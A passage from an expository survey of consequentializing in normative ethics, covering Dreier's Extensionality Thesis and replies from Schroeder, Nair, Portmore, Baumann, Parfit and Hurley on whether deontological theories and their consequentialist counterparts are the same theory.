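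Jennie Louise reached a similar conclusion in 2004, writing that "we are now all under the consequentialist umbrella". She thought the remaining question was whether value is agent-neutral or agent-relative. Dreier had also argued that philosophers should focus on the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories, and that confusing it with the contrast between consequentialism and its rivals leads to errors.

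Brown uses an analogy to show that the existence of counterparts alone does not establish Louise's conclusion. Suppose a woman hires a painter to paint her red house blue, and the painter instead builds a blue replica of it. Her own house is still red. Building a consequentialist counterpart likewise leaves the original theory unchanged, so a deontologist can accept that the counterpart exists and remain a deontologist.

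Brown suggests a way to argue that the original deontological theory is itself consequentialist. A consequentializer could use "the good" as a name for whatever ought to be maximized, much as eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" as a name for a substance they believed burning bodies release. Suppose a deontological theory permits exactly the acts that come top in some ranking. The theory then implies that people ought to maximize whatever this ranking measures, which by definition is the good. So the deontological theory itself tells people to maximize the good.

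This definition raises the worry that consequentialism is trivial. "Maximize the good" would mean "maximize what ought to be maximized", which seems to rule nothing out. Brown thinks that consequentialism would be empty if every theory could have a consequentialist counterpart, but he denies that every theory could have one. "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" is false, even though it sounds like a tautology, because there is no such substance. On Brown's view, "the thing that ought to be maximized ought to be maximized" is also false if there is no such thing, or more than one. Consequentialism therefore has content, because it rules out theories with dilemmas, satisficing or agent-relative aims. Even if the general doctrine were empty, particular versions would not be, since utilitarianism and egoism would still give conflicting verdicts.

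Dreier's 2011 conclusion is neutral between consequentialism and deontology. If a target and its counterpart are one theory in two notations, calling it deontological is as accurate as calling it consequentialist, and Dreier says he has no objection to deontologizing. Portmore had objected that the reasoning behind the umbrella view would also make everyone a Kantian and a contractualist. That would be absurd if these are rival theories, but Portmore grants that it would not be if they were notational variants, so the objection does not refute Dreier's 2011 position.

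If Dreier is right, however, consequentializing loses its usual motive, which is that many people find it attractive to think that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. Schroeder points out that if "good" just means "worthy of choice", this thought is true by definition and every theory can accept it. A counterpart also cannot be more attractive than its target theory if the two are the same theory. Dreier's argument and Portmore's project therefore cannot both succeed. Dreier instead uses the consequentialist form because writing all theories in one format makes their important differences easier to see, such as whether they give different agents different aims. Schroeder replies that philosophers have discussed that difference for years without consequentializing.

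### What goodness does besides guide choice

Schroeder describes two ways to separate goodness from choice. One is to give the notion of goodness a different role. Judgments about how good an outcome is may bear on what people should desire, hope for or regret, and these attitudes are not directly right or wrong as acts are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father ought to turn his daughter in to the police, but he might still be right to prefer the outcome in which he does not. If "better relative to him" means what he ought to prefer, then he ought to bring about the outcome that is worse relative to him.

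Foot's own account also gives goodness a role apart from choice. She explains a good state of affairs by what a benevolent person should want, and a benevolent person can want things they have no power to bring about, such as the end of a drought. So Dreier needs a further argument to get from Foot's doubt about abstract talk of good outcomes to his claim that goodness has almost no content apart from choice.

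Schroeder puts more weight on the other response, because many deontologists already accept it. They think goodness is only one of the things that make an act worth choosing. Schroeder's example is a theory Nozick considers, on which people should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and under this theory one being's gain can outweigh another's loss. The constraint against sacrifice only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and it has a different basis, the rationality and separateness of persons. A supporter of this theory therefore has a reason to use "good" for happiness alone, whereas the Rawlsian arguably has no such reason to refuse to call equality good.

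Most deontologists would let someone break a constraint to avert a catastrophe, so one might object that constraints also have degrees of strength. Schroeder replies with a suggestion from the philosopher Frances Kamm. If people may kill only to save at least fifty lives, one can describe the constraint as an absolute prohibition on killing to save fewer than fifty. On this description, it still sorts acts into only two groups.

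If goodness is separate from choice, a wrong act can have a better outcome than the permissible alternatives. Schroeder's examples include a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes and a lawyer who tricks a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. In each case he assumes the benefit falls just short of what would justify the act. A single ranking by choice-worthiness puts these acts, at best, just below the least good permissible ones, alongside giving slightly too little to charity. Schroeder thinks these acts differ from stinginess and may deserve separate treatment in theories of punishment and forgiveness.

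Dreier's best answer is that a careful copy keeps both parts of Nozick's theory. The copy can rank outcomes first by whether the agent breaks the constraint and then by total happiness. Its supporters can still notice that the doctor's act does well on happiness but badly on the constraint, and can therefore treat it differently from stinginess. The two sides would then differ only over whether to use "good" for happiness or for the whole ranking, which does look like a choice of words. Schroeder accepts that someone can recover such categories from the separate rankings, but warns that people who work with the combined ranking tend to overlook them.

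This answer works less well for hope and regret. Two theories could agree on every act and still disagree about whether the father should wish that his daughter had escaped. Dreier could say that a moral theory need not cover such attitudes, but he would have to argue for this. He could instead require the counterpart to match the target's judgments about attitudes too, but then he would be conceding that something besides deontic extension matters.

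### One ranking and two answers about what to do

Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, argues that many theories disagree about how the value of outcomes determines what people ought to do, and not about which outcomes are better. In the encyclopedia entry, Portmore illustrates the point with a case from Frank Jackson. Suppose that Erin is free to raise either arm, both or neither, with these results:

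| What Erin does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Raises both arms | Wonderful things |
| Raises neither arm | OK things |
| Raises only her right arm | OK things |
| Raises only her left arm | Dreadful things |

Erin also knows that if she raises her left arm, she will not raise her right, although she could. Should she raise her left arm?

Actualists look at what would in fact happen. If Erin raised her left arm, she would raise it alone, with dreadful results. If she did not raise it, things would be OK, so they say she ought not to raise it. Possibilists look at the best thing Erin could do that includes raising her left arm, which is raising both arms. Nothing else she can do is better, so they say she ought to raise both, and therefore ought to raise her left. Actualists and possibilists agree that wonderful is better than OK and OK is better than dreadful, but they give opposite verdicts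 about her left arm.

These two theories give different verdicts, so they are not yet a counterexample to the Extensionality Thesis. A better test compares possibilism with a counterpart in the standard consequentialist form, on which an act is obligatory if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. To match possibilism's verdict that Erin ought to raise her left arm, the counterpart must rank the dreadful outcome that would follow if she raised it above the OK outcome that would follow if she did not.

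Nair argues that translating possibilism into the standard form in general requires an implausible principle about value. The principle is that if one outcome in which someone does an act is better than a given outcome in which she does not, then so is every other outcome in which she does it. This implies that if reading a very good book is better than reading nothing, so is reading a very bad one. Nair thinks it would be uncharitable to attribute this belief to any possibilist.

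Dreier could reply that the counterpart's ranking has no meaning apart from choice, so that ranking the dreadful outcome higher is just saying that Erin ought to raise her left arm. But anyone who reads Jackson's case understands, before deciding whether Erin ought to raise her left arm, that the results of raising it alone are dreadful. Actualists and possibilists rely on this shared understanding to state their disagreement, so "dreadful" seems to mean more than the reply allows.

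A better reply connects goodness with the choice between complete courses of action. Actualists and possibilists agree that raising both arms is the best complete option, and that raising neither is better than raising only the left. On Brown's formal description of verdicts, in which an agent chooses among whole possible worlds, actualism and possibilism permit the same thing. Dreier could say that actualists and possibilists share a view about which complete options to choose, and disagree only about how to derive verdicts on parts of those options. Nair allows that Dreier may not have meant his remarks to cover such cases.

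But people often have to decide on only part of a complete option. In an example Nair takes from Michael Zimmerman, a man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding and has to reply beforehand. It would be best to accept and behave well, but if he accepted, he would misbehave, which would be worse than declining. Actualists say he should decline, and possibilists say he should accept. If only verdicts on complete options counted, actualism and possibilism would be the same theory despite this disagreement.

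Dreier could include the rule for getting from outcomes to acts among a theory's active ingredients. A copy of possibilism could then keep both the possibilist rule and the sensible ranking. This would protect the claim that a faithful copy is a notational variant, but not his further suggestion that the important differences between moral theories show up as differences over which consequences are good, because actualists and possibilists can agree about that.

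### Copying the explanation as well

Many philosophers reject the Extensionality Thesis because moral theories also explain why acts are right, a more familiar objection that Portmore has pressed. According to *Going Algorithmic*, Dreier partly acknowledges that most people find the thesis even less plausible than the claim that every theory has a counterpart. But he can respond by consequentializing the explanation too. If an act is wrong on the target theory because it shows disrespect for a person, the counterpart can explain its wrongness by counting the fact that someone has shown disrespect for a person among its bad consequences. If "bad consequence" adds nothing to the verdict about what to choose, the two explanations amount to the same thing.

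Kamm's theory of constraints is a hard case for this response. She holds that constraints rest on people's inviolability, the moral status of a being whom others may not permissibly violate. Schroeder observes that nobody's acts can change this status. A murder victim is still someone whom it was impermissible to violate. A counterpart theory would instead hold that violations are bad, which is a different claim from Kamm's. Dreier could reply that the counterpart still includes inviolability as the reason violations rank so low. But he defines active ingredients as features of outcomes, and people are inviolable whichever outcome the agent brings about. To include inviolability, he would have to allow active ingredients that are the same in every available outcome.

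Dreier's argument is most convincing when the consequentialist copy of a theory keeps all of that theory's relevant features, their weights and the rule for reaching verdicts, and when "good" just names the resulting ranking. A dispute about whether equality is good or only right-making may then be verbal. But Dreier meant to show that the whole division between consequentialism and its rivals is empty, and this requires the full Extensionality Thesis.

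Schroeder wonders whether Dreier might defend the thesis by appealing to a broader scepticism about ethics, which Schroeder finds near the end of Dreier's chapter. On this sceptical view, ethics consists only of verdicts about acts, and there are no further facts about which properties make acts right. Theories with the same verdicts could not then differ. Schroeder considers this a very strong claim that many ethicists would find counterintuitive. He thinks it would need extensive argument, which Dreier does not provide.

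## The reply that theories with the same verdicts can be rivals

Portmore has held since 2007 that consequentialism can copy another theory's verdicts, but he denies that this makes the two theories the same. He wrote in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* that moral theories "are in the business of specifying what makes acts right", so two theories can agree about every act and still contradict each other about why acts are right.

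His own project depends on this, because he means the hybrid theory he described in 2009 to improve on the theories from which he takes its verdicts. Sergio Tenenbaum calls philosophers with this aim "earnest consequentializers" because they take the difference between the traditions seriously.

### How to make a utilitarian a Kantian

Portmore offers a reductio of Jennie Louise's view that if consequentialists can copy the verdicts of other theories, everyone is a consequentialist. He points out that a similar method produces Kantian theories. Suppose a Kantian's one fundamental principle is that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never simply as a means. To "Kantianize" another theory, she takes whatever that theory considers relevant to an act's rightness and says that it determines whether the act treats humanity as an end. To Kantianize utilitarianism,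 she need only add that we treat humanity as an end if and only if we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility.

Suppose a doctor can save five patients by killing a sixth, and that this would produce the most happiness. Utilitarianism and its Kantianized copy both require the killing. A supporter of the copy would say that the doctor treats all six people as ends because she gives their interests equal weight. Most Kantians would think this a dreadful reading of Kant, but the two theories still agree on what the doctor should do.

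The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry generalizes the recipe. Suppose one theory holds that acts are right because they have feature *F*, and another that they are right because they have feature *G*. A supporter of the first can copy the second's verdicts by keeping *F* as the right-making feature and adding that an act has *F* if and only if it has *G*. For example, a contractualist could say that acts are right because they accord with principles nobody could reasonably reject, and add that these are exactly the acts that maximize utility.

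The recipe works only if *F* and *G* could always occur together. *Going Algorithmic* gives an example where they could not. In the example, a theory holds that acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and it names those people. Utilitarianism sometimes requires one of them to suffer for the greater benefit of others, so this theory cannot always give the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Kant's principle is easier to adapt because it leaves open which acts treat humanity as an end.

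Portmore's reductio then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that anyone whose theory has a consequentialist counterpart is a consequentialist.
2. By the same reasoning, anyone whose theory has a Kantian counterpart is a Kantian, and anyone whose theory has a contractualist counterpart is a contractualist.
3. Utilitarianism has counterparts of both these kinds.
4. So every utilitarian is also a Kantian and a contractualist.
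5. But these families of theories accept different fundamental principles, and nobody can consistently accept all of them as the one thing that makes acts right.

Portmore concludes that the first step is false. Dreier can avoid the contradiction by treating all these theories as notational variants, but Marius Baumann argues in *Going Algorithmic* that this is harder to believe here than with consequentializing. A consequentializer stretches the word "consequence" to cover the act itself, so a deontologist might wonder whether anything is left to dispute. Kantianizing utilitarianism doesn't stretch that word. The original theory is about outcomes in the traditional sense, and the copy offers a standard Kantian explanation. Dreier would have to say that these two explanations differ only in wording, although philosophers have often defined the two traditions against each other.

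The strength of this point depends on how we read the clause that the Kantian adds. If she intends it as a definition, so that "treating humanity as an end" just means giving equal consideration to everyone's interests, then she has renamed the utilitarian's right-making feature, and Dreier is correct about these two theories. If the phrase keeps its usual meaning, the clause is a substantive and very doubtful claim about what respect for people involves, and the two theories give different explanations. Portmore needs the second reading.

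### The believer whose God wills cruelty

Another of Portmore's examples comes from the theologian William Paley. A believer holds that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God, being perfectly good, wills people to produce the greatest happiness. A utilitarian agrees about which acts are right but thinks they are right because no alternative has a better outcome.

Suppose the believer becomes convinced that God is not good and wills people to torture children for fun. He would then have to accept that torturing children for fun is right. A utilitarian who became convinced of the same thing would not have to, because her view of what is right doesn't depend on what God wills.

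In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore uses the trolley problem to separate an act's ultimate right-making feature from the deeper rationale for its rightness. In this case, someone can flip a switch to save several people from a runaway trolley. Suppose that flipping it would maximize the good by saving the most lives. For a classical utilitarian, the act's ultimate right-making feature is that it maximizes the good, not that it saves the most lives, since she thinks it would be wrong to save the most lives if this failed to maximize the good.

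One can still ask why maximizing the good makes an act right. Some utilitarians, such as G. E. Moore, thought that "right" means "produces the best outcome". For them, this fact about meaning ultimately explains why flipping the switch is right, but it is a fact about a word rather than a feature of the act.

In the believer's theory, the right-making feature is accordance with God's will, and the rationale is that God is perfectly good and so wills the greatest happiness. Although this rationale includes what utilitarians care about, Portmore classifies the theory by its right-making feature, as a theory about God's will. Classifying theories this way also lets him give his own consequentialist account of constraints a Kantian rationale.

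The example bears on Dreier's view only if the two theories are deontically equivalent. If God could have willed cruelty, there is a possible world in which the believer's theory permits torture for fun and the utilitarian's forbids it, and Dreier would agree that the theories are different. So suppose that God is good in every possible world, as many theists believe. The theories' verdicts then match in every possible world, but a God who wills cruelty is impossible. The believer can still ask what he would have to conclude if he were wrong about God, much as a mathematician can ask what would follow if a conjecture were false without knowing whether it could be false.

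On this version, the believer and the utilitarian would revise their verdicts differently if they changed their minds about God. Dreier could say that such revisions are not part of a moral view. But after the same discovery, one would accept torture and the other would not, and each could defend the new position by citing the theory they had held all along. It is therefore odd to say that they had held the same theory.

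The same test distinguishes theories that share a right-making feature. Two believers might agree that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. One thinks God wills it because happiness is good, and the other thinks God simply chose it. If both came to doubt that happiness is good, only the first would have to reconsider what God wills. So the torture example supports Portmore's claim that theories with different right-making features are different theories, but it doesn't rule out that the rationale is also part of a theory.

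### Verdicts as evidence

Philosophers of science call theories underdetermined when the evidence fits several incompatible ones and so cannot show which is true. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine made the problem famous. Dietrich and List suggested that deontically equivalent moral theories are a similar case, and Baumann developed the idea in a 2019 article and a 2025 book. He treats judgments about particular acts like scientific observations. A target theory and its counterpart fit the same judgments but give explanations that cannot both be true.

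People often object that consequentialism would require a doctor to kill a healthy patient for her organs, or that Kantianism would require someone to tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann says that such cases can count against a particular theory but not against a whole tradition, since some other theory in the tradition gives the intuitive verdict.

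Quine came to think that theories with the same observational content need not conflict. Suppose someone takes a physics textbook and swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new book contains the sentence "molecules are smaller than electrons", but nobody would think its author had a rival theory, because the author has only used the words for different things. Quine proposed treating any apparent conflict between observationally equivalent theories in the same way.

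In *Skeptical Repercussions*, Baumann says that Dreier's argument has the same structure as Quine's. Quine dismisses differences between theories that do not affect observation, and Dreier dismisses those that do not affect action. Baumann thinks this is more plausible in physics than in ethics, because people have no grasp of what an electron is apart from physical theory. But they have some idea of a good outcome before they take up any moral theory, and deontologists rely on it when they deny that outcomes are all that matters.

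This reply works well for ordinary goodness. But counterpart theories with constraints use the phrase "better relative to Abe", which is much more like the theoretical term "electron". If people understand the phrase only through the theory, Quine's move looks plausible again. Portmore has an answer, because he explains the relative ranking in terms of what Abe ought to prefer, and people have views about that before they have a theory. These views don't just restate verdicts about acts, since the father who ought to turn his daughter in may still be right to prefer the outcome in which he does not.

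### Whether other standards can decide

Two theories can fit the same evidence without being equally believable. Larry Laudan pointed out that creationists can make their theory entail the same observations as its scientific rival, and this doesn't worry scientists. Portmore can therefore accept that verdicts alone don't decide between a theory and its counterpart, and argue that the counterpart does better by other standards.

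He appeals mainly to what consequentialists call the Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. But a counterpart theory with constraints has to replace "best" with "best relative to the agent". Mark Schroeder (not the Schroeder who wrote about Dreier) objects that he cannot find the new version compelling because he doesn't understand it. Dreier replies that relative goodness is an ordinary notion. When a chess player judges that a move is good, she means that it is good relative to her position in the game, not that her opponent should welcome it or that winning will improve her life. Portmore instead reformulates the idea as the claim that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer.

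Deontologists can claim a different advantage, which Baumann calls independence from axiology, the theory of value. Since they don't think an act's rightness depends only on the value of its outcome, they can say that five killings are worse than one and still forbid the one. A consequentialist who wants the same verdict must give very different values to otherwise similar acts, depending on who does them and when. Christopher Woodard thinks such claims about value would be very hard to believe on their own.

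A consequentialist theory that copies another theory's verdicts can lose the simplicity that made utilitarianism attractive. Shelly Kagan calls a moral theory simple if it derives many complicated judgments from a few basic principles, and utilitarianism does this with a single principle and a single good. But a counterpart theory has to include everything that its target treats as relevant in its ranking of outcomes. If W. D. Ross's theory recognizes several duties, its counterpart needs a ranking that reflects all of them, which makes it about as complicated as the original. Deontologists who copy utilitarianism face a similar problem, since they may keep a short list of duties but need a long manual for weighing them.

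For the same reason, unity doesn't clearly favour either side. Baumann says that we expect a moral theory to reveal connections between its verdicts. All the verdicts of a counterpart theory come from one ranking, but if the copyist built that ranking from a list of unrelated duties, the duties are still unrelated.

In some cases, fit with other beliefs is a better standard. An atheist has a good reason to prefer utilitarianism to Paley's theory, because she thinks there is no divine will for acts to accord with. But her atheism doesn't help her choose between a deontological theory and its consequentialist counterpart, since neither needs to mention God. The beliefs relevant to that choice concern value, preference and the nature of action, and philosophers disagree about those as well.

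The remaining standard is that a theory should not contain adjustments made only to get the right results. Robert Nozick called such constructions "gimmicky" in 1974. A theory that Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism illustrates the worry. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Intuitively, you may keep the tablets or give them away. The theory ranks outcomes once by other people's welfare and once by a total in which your own welfare counts ten times. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

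| | Welfare of others | Total with your welfare × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Help two strangers | 2 | 2 |
| Help eleven strangers | 11 | 11 |

If you can help two strangers, neither act beats the other on both rankings, so you may do either. If you can help eleven, keeping the tablets is wrong. The threshold depends on the multiplier, which is ten, and nothing in the theory explains why it should be ten instead of eight or twenty. Portmore concedes that the number seems arbitrary and the double ranking ad hoc, and he has tried to develop better versions.

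Baumann does not think that a theory is ad hoc just because someone built it by copying. People could have arrived at the same theory in another way, and how they found it has no bearing on whether it is true. Portmore describes one other way, which he calls the coherentist procedure. The consequentialist holds fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. She then adjusts her judgments about acts and about what agents ought to prefer until they fit together.

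This makes the ranking less artificial, but it no longer guarantees a match with the target theory. If a judgment about preference is firm enough, she may have to give up one of the target's verdicts. The Footian procedure, which derives the ranking from the target's verdicts, guarantees the match but gives the ranking no independent support. A counterpart could match its target exactly and also have a well-supported ranking, but neither procedure guarantees that one exists.

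These standards don't favour consequentialism or deontology in general. Baumann recommends comparing theories case by case, and warns against assuming that a theory built to copy another's verdicts keeps the virtues of its own tradition. The copying can remove the feature that made that tradition attractive.

### Parfit's three theories

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) provides a case that doesn't rely on a recipe. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism converge, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. John Stuart Mill and Richard Hare had already questioned the opposition between Kantianism and consequentialism, as Baumann (2025) notes in *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies*, but Parfit argued for agreement at far greater length. The three theories are:

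- **Kantian:** an act is right if it follows from principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- **Contractualist:** an act is right if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it.
- **Rule-consequentialist:** an act is right if it follows from "optimific" principles, the ones whose acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit argued that the same principles pass all three tests. If so, the theories agree about every act to which those principles apply, including acts nobody has considered. He wanted to defend moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Baumann (2018) explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* that Parfit was responding to the argument that widespread moral disagreement casts doubt on such truths. If the main traditions agree, the disagreement is less worrying.

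Baumann replies that the convergence leaves a disagreement about why acts are right. Suppose all three theories forbid breaking a certain promise. Their supporters can still dispute whether breaking it is wrong because nobody could reasonably reject a principle against it, or because general acceptance of that principle has good results. *Are We climbing the same mountain?* makes a similar distinction, holding that normative theories could agree in substance, though this is unlikely, but that agreement in explanation is conceptually impossible.

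The standards that might separate a theory from its counterpart help even less with these three theories. All three use the same principles about promising, killing and so on, so they are about equally simple. None requires the claim that my breaking a promise is worse relative to me than your breaking one. The Compelling Idea doesn't support the consequentialist theory either, because rule-consequentialism sometimes forbids an act that would have the best outcome.

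But Parfit's case does not include act-consequentialism, the theory at issue between Dreier and Portmore. He also rejected consequentializing as a route to real convergence because it doesn't use an ordinary notion of goodness. He classed his Kantian theory as a form of contractualism, which makes the agreement between those two less surprising, and many ethicists dispute parts of his argument. Still, if he did find the best theories, the result would matter more than a single example would in science, because a moral theory usually aims to cover all of morality, whereas an underdetermined theory in biology leaves chemistry untouched.

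### Doubts about moral explanation

Baumann draws a sceptical conclusion. In *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (2022), Baumann presents underdetermination as a threat to moral realism, and *Skeptical Repercussions* sets out the argument in steps:

1. Even our best moral theories have deontically equivalent rivals.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. When people face equally believable rivals, they should withhold belief.
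4. So people should withhold belief in even our best moral theories.

The second step is the hardest to establish. A realist can say that simplicity or some other virtue will favour one theory. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen denies that such virtues are evidence of truth, and thinks they only make a theory more convenient to use. This view is controversial, since people constantly prefer simpler explanations in everyday reasoning. Baumann thinks moral sceptics don't need it, because they need only one case in which the virtues fail to decide between theories, provided it involves the best moral theory.

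The rivals agree on the verdicts, so the argument mainly threatens belief in their explanations. In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann models a view called constructive deonticism on van Fraassen's account of science. Van Fraassen holds that scientists can accept a theory while believing only what it implies about observable things. Constructive deonticism similarly allows us to accept a moral theory for its verdicts without believing its account of what makes acts right.

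Even this doubter can agree with Portmore that deontically equivalent theories are rivals. Someone can see that two explanations conflict without knowing which is true, or even while thinking that there are no explanatory facts in ethics and that all such explanations are false. Two people who blame a fire on different ghosts disagree, although there are no ghosts. To conclude that the theories are identical, a doubter has to claim that moral explanations have no content of their own, or that they don't belong in moral theories.

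Schroeder finds in Dreier's chapter a general scepticism about whether anyone can know which explanation is correct. Baumann doubts that Dreier relies on it, because Dreier's argument is about what "good outcome" means. If Baumann is right, Dreier has to show that "right because God wills it" adds nothing to a list of right acts. But a believer who gives this explanation would accept torture if he changed his mind about God, and a utilitarian would not.

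Someone who denies that there are explanatory facts could say that "because" merely expresses this readiness to revise one's verdicts. The believer and the utilitarian would then not disagree about any further fact, though Portmore thinks they do. But they would still differ in what they would do if their other beliefs changed, and a list of the acts they now call right would not include that difference.

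## Hurley's objection that matching verdicts gives consequentialism no support

Dreier and Portmore disagree about whether a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory. Paul Hurley argues in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* (2013) that the existence of such counterparts gives no one a reason to be a consequentialist. He grants for the sake of argument that consequentialists can match the verdicts of any plausible rival, but replies that their rivals can match theirs just as easily. In later work he withdraws the concession and argues that the consequentialist counterparts of Kantian and Aristotelian ethics don't match the originals' verdicts.

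### Two ideas that seem to favour consequentialism

If each kind of theory can copy the other's verdicts, consequentialists need a further reason to prefer their version. Hurley thinks they rely on two ideas. The Compelling Idea is that it is always permissible to do what is best, and consequentialists take "what is best" to mean whatever brings about the best outcome. The Explanatory Thought is that facts about what is good explain facts about what people ought to do.

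The Compelling Idea is weaker than consequentialism, because it permits people to bring about the best outcome but doesn't require them to. Samuel Scheffler used it in 1982 to argue for a theory that lets people decline to produce the best outcome when they would have to sacrifice too much. But even this idea conflicts with constraints, since it permits someone to lie if that prevents two lies by others.

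A consequentialist might try to accommodate constraints by adding more goods to the single scale she uses to rank everyone's outcomes. Suppose she adds respect for persons, so that an outcome with fewer acts of disrespect is better. Hurley is willing to accept this ranking but denies that it supports consequentialism. For a Kantian, respecting a person includes refusing to use her as a mere means to a better overall outcome. Anyone who counts such respect as a good has already accepted that it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome.

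Hurley finds the same point in a dilemma that Bernard Williams posed. If consequentialists ignore people's commitments to honesty, loyalty and justice, their account of good outcomes is shallow. If they include those commitments, some of them will sometimes require a person not to maximize the total. Hurley agrees that the value he has chosen is hostile to consequentialism from the start, since his point is that a value can belong in the ranking of outcomes even if maximizing it is the wrong response to it. He allows that consequentialists might find a richer list of goods that avoids the problem.

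### What a relative ranking gives up

Consequentializers avoid this conflict by letting the ranking vary between agents, but Hurley argues that they then lose their claim to the two ideas. Suppose Abe will lose his job if he keeps his promise. *Keep* is then worse than *Break*, both overall and for him. A consequentialist who thinks Abe must not break his promise has to say that *Keep* is nevertheless better *relative to* Abe.

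Mark Schroeder says he cannot understand this notion, although he understands "good" and "good for". His objection matters because people are supposed to find the Compelling Idea attractive before they accept a theory, so the idea cannot rely on a notion that only the theory explains.

Dreier's comparison with chess, in which a move is good relative to a player's position, only partly answers this. The move is good because it serves the player's aim of winning, which she has before anyone evaluates the move. It is less clear what aim of Abe's makes *Keep* good relative to him, unless it is the aim of doing what he ought. Portmore avoids the phrase "good relative to" by asking which outcome Abe has most reason to prefer. That is easier to understand, but it is no longer obviously the thought that drew people to utilitarianism.

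A counterpart theory can also lose the Explanatory Thought. A ranking built by the Footian procedure may record the target theory's verdicts without explaining why any act is right. Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel".

Portmore pointed out to Hurley that how we learn about a ranking is separate from what the ranking explains. A doctor may learn of an infection only from the patient's fever, although the infection explains the fever. Similarly, people might learn how outcomes rank only by consulting their verdicts about acts, even if the ranking makes those acts right. Hurley accepts this distinction but claims that the copying method *allows* for rankings that explain nothing, so a theory's having a counterpart does not show that the counterpart satisfies the Explanatory Thought. This objection does not affect Dreier, because he accepts the Compelling Idea but not the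 Explanatory Thought.

### Deontologizing

Hurley reverses Dreier's and Portmore's recipe to construct deontological theories that match consequentialist verdicts. A deontologizer takes whatever a consequentialist considers relevant to ranking outcomes and treats it as a reason for or against acting. On the resulting theory, the best act is the one that good reasons decisively support, and people ought to do the best act. Portmore's Kantianizing adds a specific principle about humanity, but Hurley's recipe doesn't specify which reasons are good.

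Hurley uses the example of rational egoism, the theory that people ought to do whatever leads to the best outcome for themselves. Suppose Nadia can take either of two jobs, and the first would make her life go better. The usual version of egoism ranks the two outcomes by how good they are for Nadia, and she ought to bring about the higher-ranked one. On the deontologized version, the fact that the first job would make her life go better is a decisive reason to take it. Taking it is therefore the best thing for her to do, and so she ought to take it. The two versions give the same verdict in every case, because the deontologized version counts as reasons exactly the facts that the original uses to rank outcomes.

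Hurley thinks the same method works for utilitarianism and the other standard consequentialist theories. This suggests what he calls a telic equivalence thesis: for any plausible consequentialist theory, one can construct an equivalent version of deontology.

A natural complaint is that deontologized egoism is still egoism. Nadia is still supposed to care only about her own life, and describing her view in terms of reasons and best acts hardly makes her a deontologist. But this complaint helps Hurley, because if redescribing egoism in terms of best acts doesn't turn it into deontology, it is hard to see why redescribing deontology in terms of best outcomes relative to the agent should turn it into consequentialism. He claims only that the two procedures are on a par, so neither supports the theory whose format it uses.

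Dreier accepts that theories can be written in either format, but he thinks there is a reason to choose the consequentialist one. He argues that a theory is less plausible if it seems to conflict with the Compelling Idea, and that consequentializing the theory removes the apparent conflict without changing its substance. Dreier assumes here that the deontological format really does conflict with the Compelling Idea, which Hurley denies.

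### Best outcomes and best acts

Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, distinguishes three claims:

- **General Idea:** it is always morally permissible to do what's best.
- **Outcome Idea:** it is always morally permissible to do what brings about the best outcome.
- **Action Idea:** it is always morally permissible to do what it is best to do.

Hurley agrees that the General Idea is compelling, but thinks that consequentialists have passed off the Outcome Idea as the same claim. People evaluate acts as well as outcomes. Someone who stays at a party out of weakness of will, although she judges that it would be better to go home, is comparing two things she could do. On the Action Idea, "best" applies to acts in this way, and the best act is the one that good reasons decisively support.

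The Action Idea fits easily with constraints. Suppose Abe's promise gives him a decisive reason to keep it, even though Bert and Carl will then break theirs. Keeping it is the best thing for him to do, although it does not lead to the best outcome. Hurley quotes Thomas Nagel on such cases: "what happens will be better" but "I will have done something worse". A deontologist can therefore say that Abe does what is best without inventing a new kind of goodness for outcomes. Each person's reasons depend on her own promises and circumstances, so different people can have different best acts.

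Hurley thinks that this framework satisfies the Explanatory Thought too. Within it, Abe ought to keep his promise because that is the best act open to him, given his reasons. Michael Smith has argued that, unless we simply appeal to the obligation itself, we can explain how strict an obligation is only by how much good people do by fulfilling it. On Hurley's view, we can instead explain this by comparing the strength of the reasons for each act.

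This explanation is thin. If "the best act" just means "the act with decisive reasons in its favour", then saying that Abe ought to do the best act comes close to saying that he ought to do what he ought to do. The real explanation is the promise. Hurley admits this thinness but regards it as an advantage, because the Explanatory Thought is supposed to be a platitude that both sides accept. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the platitude to rule out deontology, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a substantive account of which reasons are good.

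The Action Idea is also open to dispute, because it implies that morality never forbids what a person has most reason to do. Someone who thinks self-interest can outweigh morality will deny this, since she believes people sometimes have most reason to act wrongly. In support of the idea, Hurley cites several philosophers who find it odd to blame someone for an act while agreeing that he had conclusive reasons for it.

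Consequentialists can also accept the Action Idea and argue that it leads back to outcomes. Portmore holds that Abe ought to do what he has most reason to do, and that this depends on which of the available worlds he has most reason to want. John Broome similarly identifies the goodness of an act with the goodness of its consequences. On either view, the best act is the one that brings about the highest-ranked outcome.

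Hurley replies that this is a controversial theory about reasons, and that it replaces the intuition that was supposed to support consequentialism. He draws on Stephen Darwall's example of music. A musician normally values playing, not merely the fact that she plays. Someone who only wanted her life story to include having played would gladly accept that result without the playing, if she could somehow get it. Most musicians are not like this, so not every reason to do something seems to be a reason to make it true that one does it.
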